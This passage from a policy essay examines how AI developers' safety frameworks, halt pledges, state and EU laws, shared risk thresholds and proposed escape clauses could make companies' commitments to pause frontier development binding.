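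The same assessment, from December 2025, scored twelve companies on whether they had a clear policy to halt development if their safeguards were inadequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored highest, at 50 per cent, and the other eight scored 25 per cent or less. OpenAI promised to halt development at its highest danger level, but the promise did not cover withdrawing models already in use. Meta's promise applied only if its model "uniquely" made a catastrophe possible, so a similar model from a rival could free Meta from the promise. xAI wrote only that it "may" shut down a system temporarily. Anthropic's score was based on a promise to pause, which it dropped two months later.

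These scores measure wording, and a company with a vague document may still behave well. But wording matters when rivals are supposed to rely on a pledge. xAI rewrote its framework between February and August 2025, replacing "would" with "may" throughout and dropping a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. A rival that had made its own restraint depend on xAI's would have had to work out its commitment again.

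### Laws that hold companies to their own documents

SB 53, the California law in force since January 2026, adds a penalty that a company cannot waive. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. For the smallest of these, $1 million is less than a day's sales, so the fine alone would hardly offset the gain from an important launch. Bad publicity and legal costs might matter more. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* adds that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation, as the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex showed.

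A company can also change its framework. Under SB 53, it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. A company could therefore loosen a threshold, release a model the next day and explain the change three weeks later.

New York's RAISE Act nearly set its own standard. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. Like that law, it will mainly hold companies to frameworks they write themselves. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

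Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. They set the size of the harm, but companies still choose which test result would show that a model had become too dangerous.

The European Union's Code of Practice gives a regulator a larger role. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for makers of general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Signatories must send their frameworks, which have to meet the Code's criteria, to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. The companies still define their own levels of risk and decide what is acceptable, but the AI Office can challenge their reasoning. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the Act. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover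 or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about eleven days' sales, which is closer in scale to what a company might gain by going ahead.

### A common unit of danger

A conditional pledge is hard to keep if the companies measure danger differently. The company in the worked example needs to know whether its rival's model has passed the point at which both should pause. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, define their cyberattack thresholds in different terms. In July 2026, Anterola and colleagues proposed a minimum threshold for all companies and a shared way of measuring it. Companies could still set stricter thresholds.

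The proposal estimates the yearly harm from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attempted attacks by their chance of success and by the harm from each success. The harm that an AI model adds is the difference between this estimate with the model and without it. The proposal then adjusts the result for who can use the model, so a company that lets anyone download its model would reach the threshold sooner than one that offers the same model only to vetted customers.

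The numbers are still very uncertain. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime does about $500 billion of harm a year, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that increased this harm by 1 per cent would add between $1 billion and $10 billion, even if everyone agreed on the 1 per cent. They chose many of the other figures themselves, as illustrations. For biological weapons, they found too little evidence to propose a number. For automated AI research, they suggest a threshold based on whether AI progress has clearly sped up from its earlier trend.

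*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a different common unit, proposed by the AI Futures Project. Outside assessors would estimate how much risk of human extinction or a similar disaster each leading company was creating, and no company could exceed a monthly limit of, for example, 1 per cent. The assessors could then compare companies directly, but they would have to estimate the chance of something that has never happened, and a company could always dispute their estimate.

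Neither proposal would bind anyone by itself. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders could use common thresholds to compare and audit companies now, but that enforcing them would require a body with the power to inspect and punish. Anthropic's policy also describes third-party supervision of all the leading developers as probably the best way to implement its recommendations.

### Asking governments to bind everyone

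On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. By late September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to Fudenberg and Koh. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The focus on tools fits the worked example, because countries and companies could rely on smaller penalties if they could check what the others were doing. The letter did not commit the signatories' employers to slowing down.

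In November, Amodei made a more detailed proposal in the essay that also announced the delay to his company's next model. He called for a law requiring leading developers to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators to their offices. The government could block training it judged too risky. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

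This would change the worked example more than any pledge could. If the law held the rival to the same wait, neither company would have to fear pausing alone, and a penalty a little above 2 would be enough. Evaluators inside both companies would make it harder to hide work. The wait would also limit speed directly, which audits fail to do in Gan's model.

Somebody would have to decide whether a model is "much stronger" than the last one, and a company could release several smaller improvements instead to avoid the wait. A fixed wait may also end before the safeguards are ready, so the power to block training would have to cover the more dangerous cases. The law would not apply to developers abroad. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up if the leading developers halted. If so, one wait of 60 to 90 days would use up only part of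 the lead, but several in a row could use up all of it.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". He meant that the leading companies would use regulation to protect themselves from competition. The worry is reasonable, since a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can afford resident evaluators much more easily than a new one. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia were among the companies at a White House meeting on how the government would review new models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the resulting rules were not public.

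But Amodei would have reason to want a law that bound his rivals whether he was protecting Anthropic's market or sincerely wanted to slow down. As the worked example shows, even a sincere company would ask for such a law, because it would lose too much by pausing alone. His motives are therefore weak evidence of whether the law would be good. Its effect on small companies is better evidence, and legislators could reduce that effect by applying the rules only to the few developers with the most powerful models.

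The table compares the devices by who judges a breach and what it costs.

| Device | Who judges | What a breach costs | What the company must keep to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's competitor clauses | Anthropic | Reputation | Its own policy, which it can revise |
| OpenAI's competitor clause | OpenAI | Reputation | Its own framework, which it can revise |
| White House Accord, as Gan describes it | Auditors | No set penalty | Safety controls, with no limit on speed |
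| SB 53 | California's attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million per violation | Its own framework, which it can revise |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's attorney general and courts | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Its own framework, which it can revise |
| EU Code of Practice | The European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover, under the AI Act | Its own framework, which must meet common criteria |
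| Amodei's proposal | Outside testers and the government | The government could block training | A common wait and common tests |

None of the devices now in force sets a fixed level of danger at which every company must stop.

### The case against rigid rules

Fixed thresholds can be wrong, and a company that cannot change them must keep following them anyway. Anthropic's first policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could copy itself and survive without human help. A year later, the company decided that this ability, at the level it had originally described, did not justify the stricter safeguards, and it made the threshold a trigger for further checks instead. It has also redefined its threshold for automated AI research twice since February 2026, and admits that the idea "has proven difficult to operationalize".

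Strict rules can also make people spend their effort on meeting the wording. Anthropic's first policy required it to test its models every three months, and the company later wrote that this had pushed staff to test often rather than thoroughly. Among its lapses from that year, Anthropic also listed replacing some of the test tasks named in the policy with tasks it considered better. That change could have both shifted the criteria and improved the tests.

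Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, thinks binding commitments are harder to get right than he once believed. He expects staff who find a safeguard unreasonable to follow its wording while ignoring its purpose, and to resent safety work in general. He prefers public goals that are ambitious but achievable, and compares them to a runner's personal best, which motivates her more than the world record would. He thinks embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews can create much of the pressure to meet such goals without a threat to stop training.

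He is probably right about most safety work, where the main risk is that busy people will put it off. Anthropic's preparations for ASL-3 support his view. But his approach leaves out the situation thresholds were meant for. Anthropic set its new goals after asking the people who would do the work whether they could manage it. Goals chosen this way will seldom require the company to give up a launch, even if the danger warrants it. If a model needs safeguards that would take another year to build, the company needs to have decided in advance what it will do without them.

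### An escape that costs something

The choice between a rigid promise and a flexible goal is an old problem in economics. A government may promise low inflation and later be tempted to allow more inflation to create jobs. It can resist by handing control to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does, but the banker may then respond too little to a severe recession. Susanne Lohmann showed in *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) that the government does best if it can overrule the banker but faces a penalty for doing so that is above zero and not prohibitive. The penalty deters the government from overruling the banker in ordinary times. It would not do so in a severe crisis, and the banker, who knows this, adjusts policy enough to avoid being overruled.

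In the worked example, the company might promise to pause and set the penalty for breaking that promise at 15. The penalty would keep the company to its promise if a rival's launch made going ahead worth 10. If going ahead were worth 40, perhaps because only the new model could stop an attack already under way, the company would accept the penalty and go ahead. The directors therefore would not have to foresee every emergency when they wrote the promise.

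Karnofsky doubts that an escape clause would work like this. He fears that if a company used one today, nobody would be alarmed, and other developers would learn that they could abandon their commitments as soon as keeping them became inconvenient. This is a strong objection to clauses that require only a public statement, such as OpenAI's. A company could answer it by depositing money that it would lose if it used the clause. Someone else would have to hold the deposit, because people who might one day have to pay a penalty themselves may waive it, as EU finance ministers did when they set fines at zero.

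A penalty for overriding the threshold can also lead to wrong decisions, because it makes the choice depend on the size of the gain and not the reason for it. If the penalty is 15, a commercial gain of 20 would justify an override just as a real emergency would. The company might also discover that its danger test was faulty but leave the mistake uncorrected, because it was losing only 5 from it. Lohmann's argument therefore works best alongside a separate procedure for changing the threshold itself.

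A notice period would help a threshold bind. The company could tighten a threshold at once but would have to announce any loosening 90 days before it took effect. A wrong threshold could then cause only about three months of unnecessary delay. The directors would also have to propose a loosening before they knew which rival would launch in the week it took effect. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. Under a 90-day rule, it would have had to meet the old standard, delay the launch or pay for an exception.

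Requiring outside consent would protect against directors who plan further ahead. Drug trials have a similar safeguard in their monitoring committees. Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust before changing the policy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave the trustees the power to demand outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. It could also give them a veto over any change that loosens a threshold. The trustees might sometimes be wrong too, but they would not have been under the day-to-day pressure of losing customers.

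A company that adopted all of this alone would still give up 10 whenever its rival went ahead, so few are likely to volunteer. Legislators could apply the same procedure to every large developer without choosing the thresholds themselves. In California, they could start by requiring companies to publish a looser framework 90 days before it takes effect, instead of up to 30 days afterwards.
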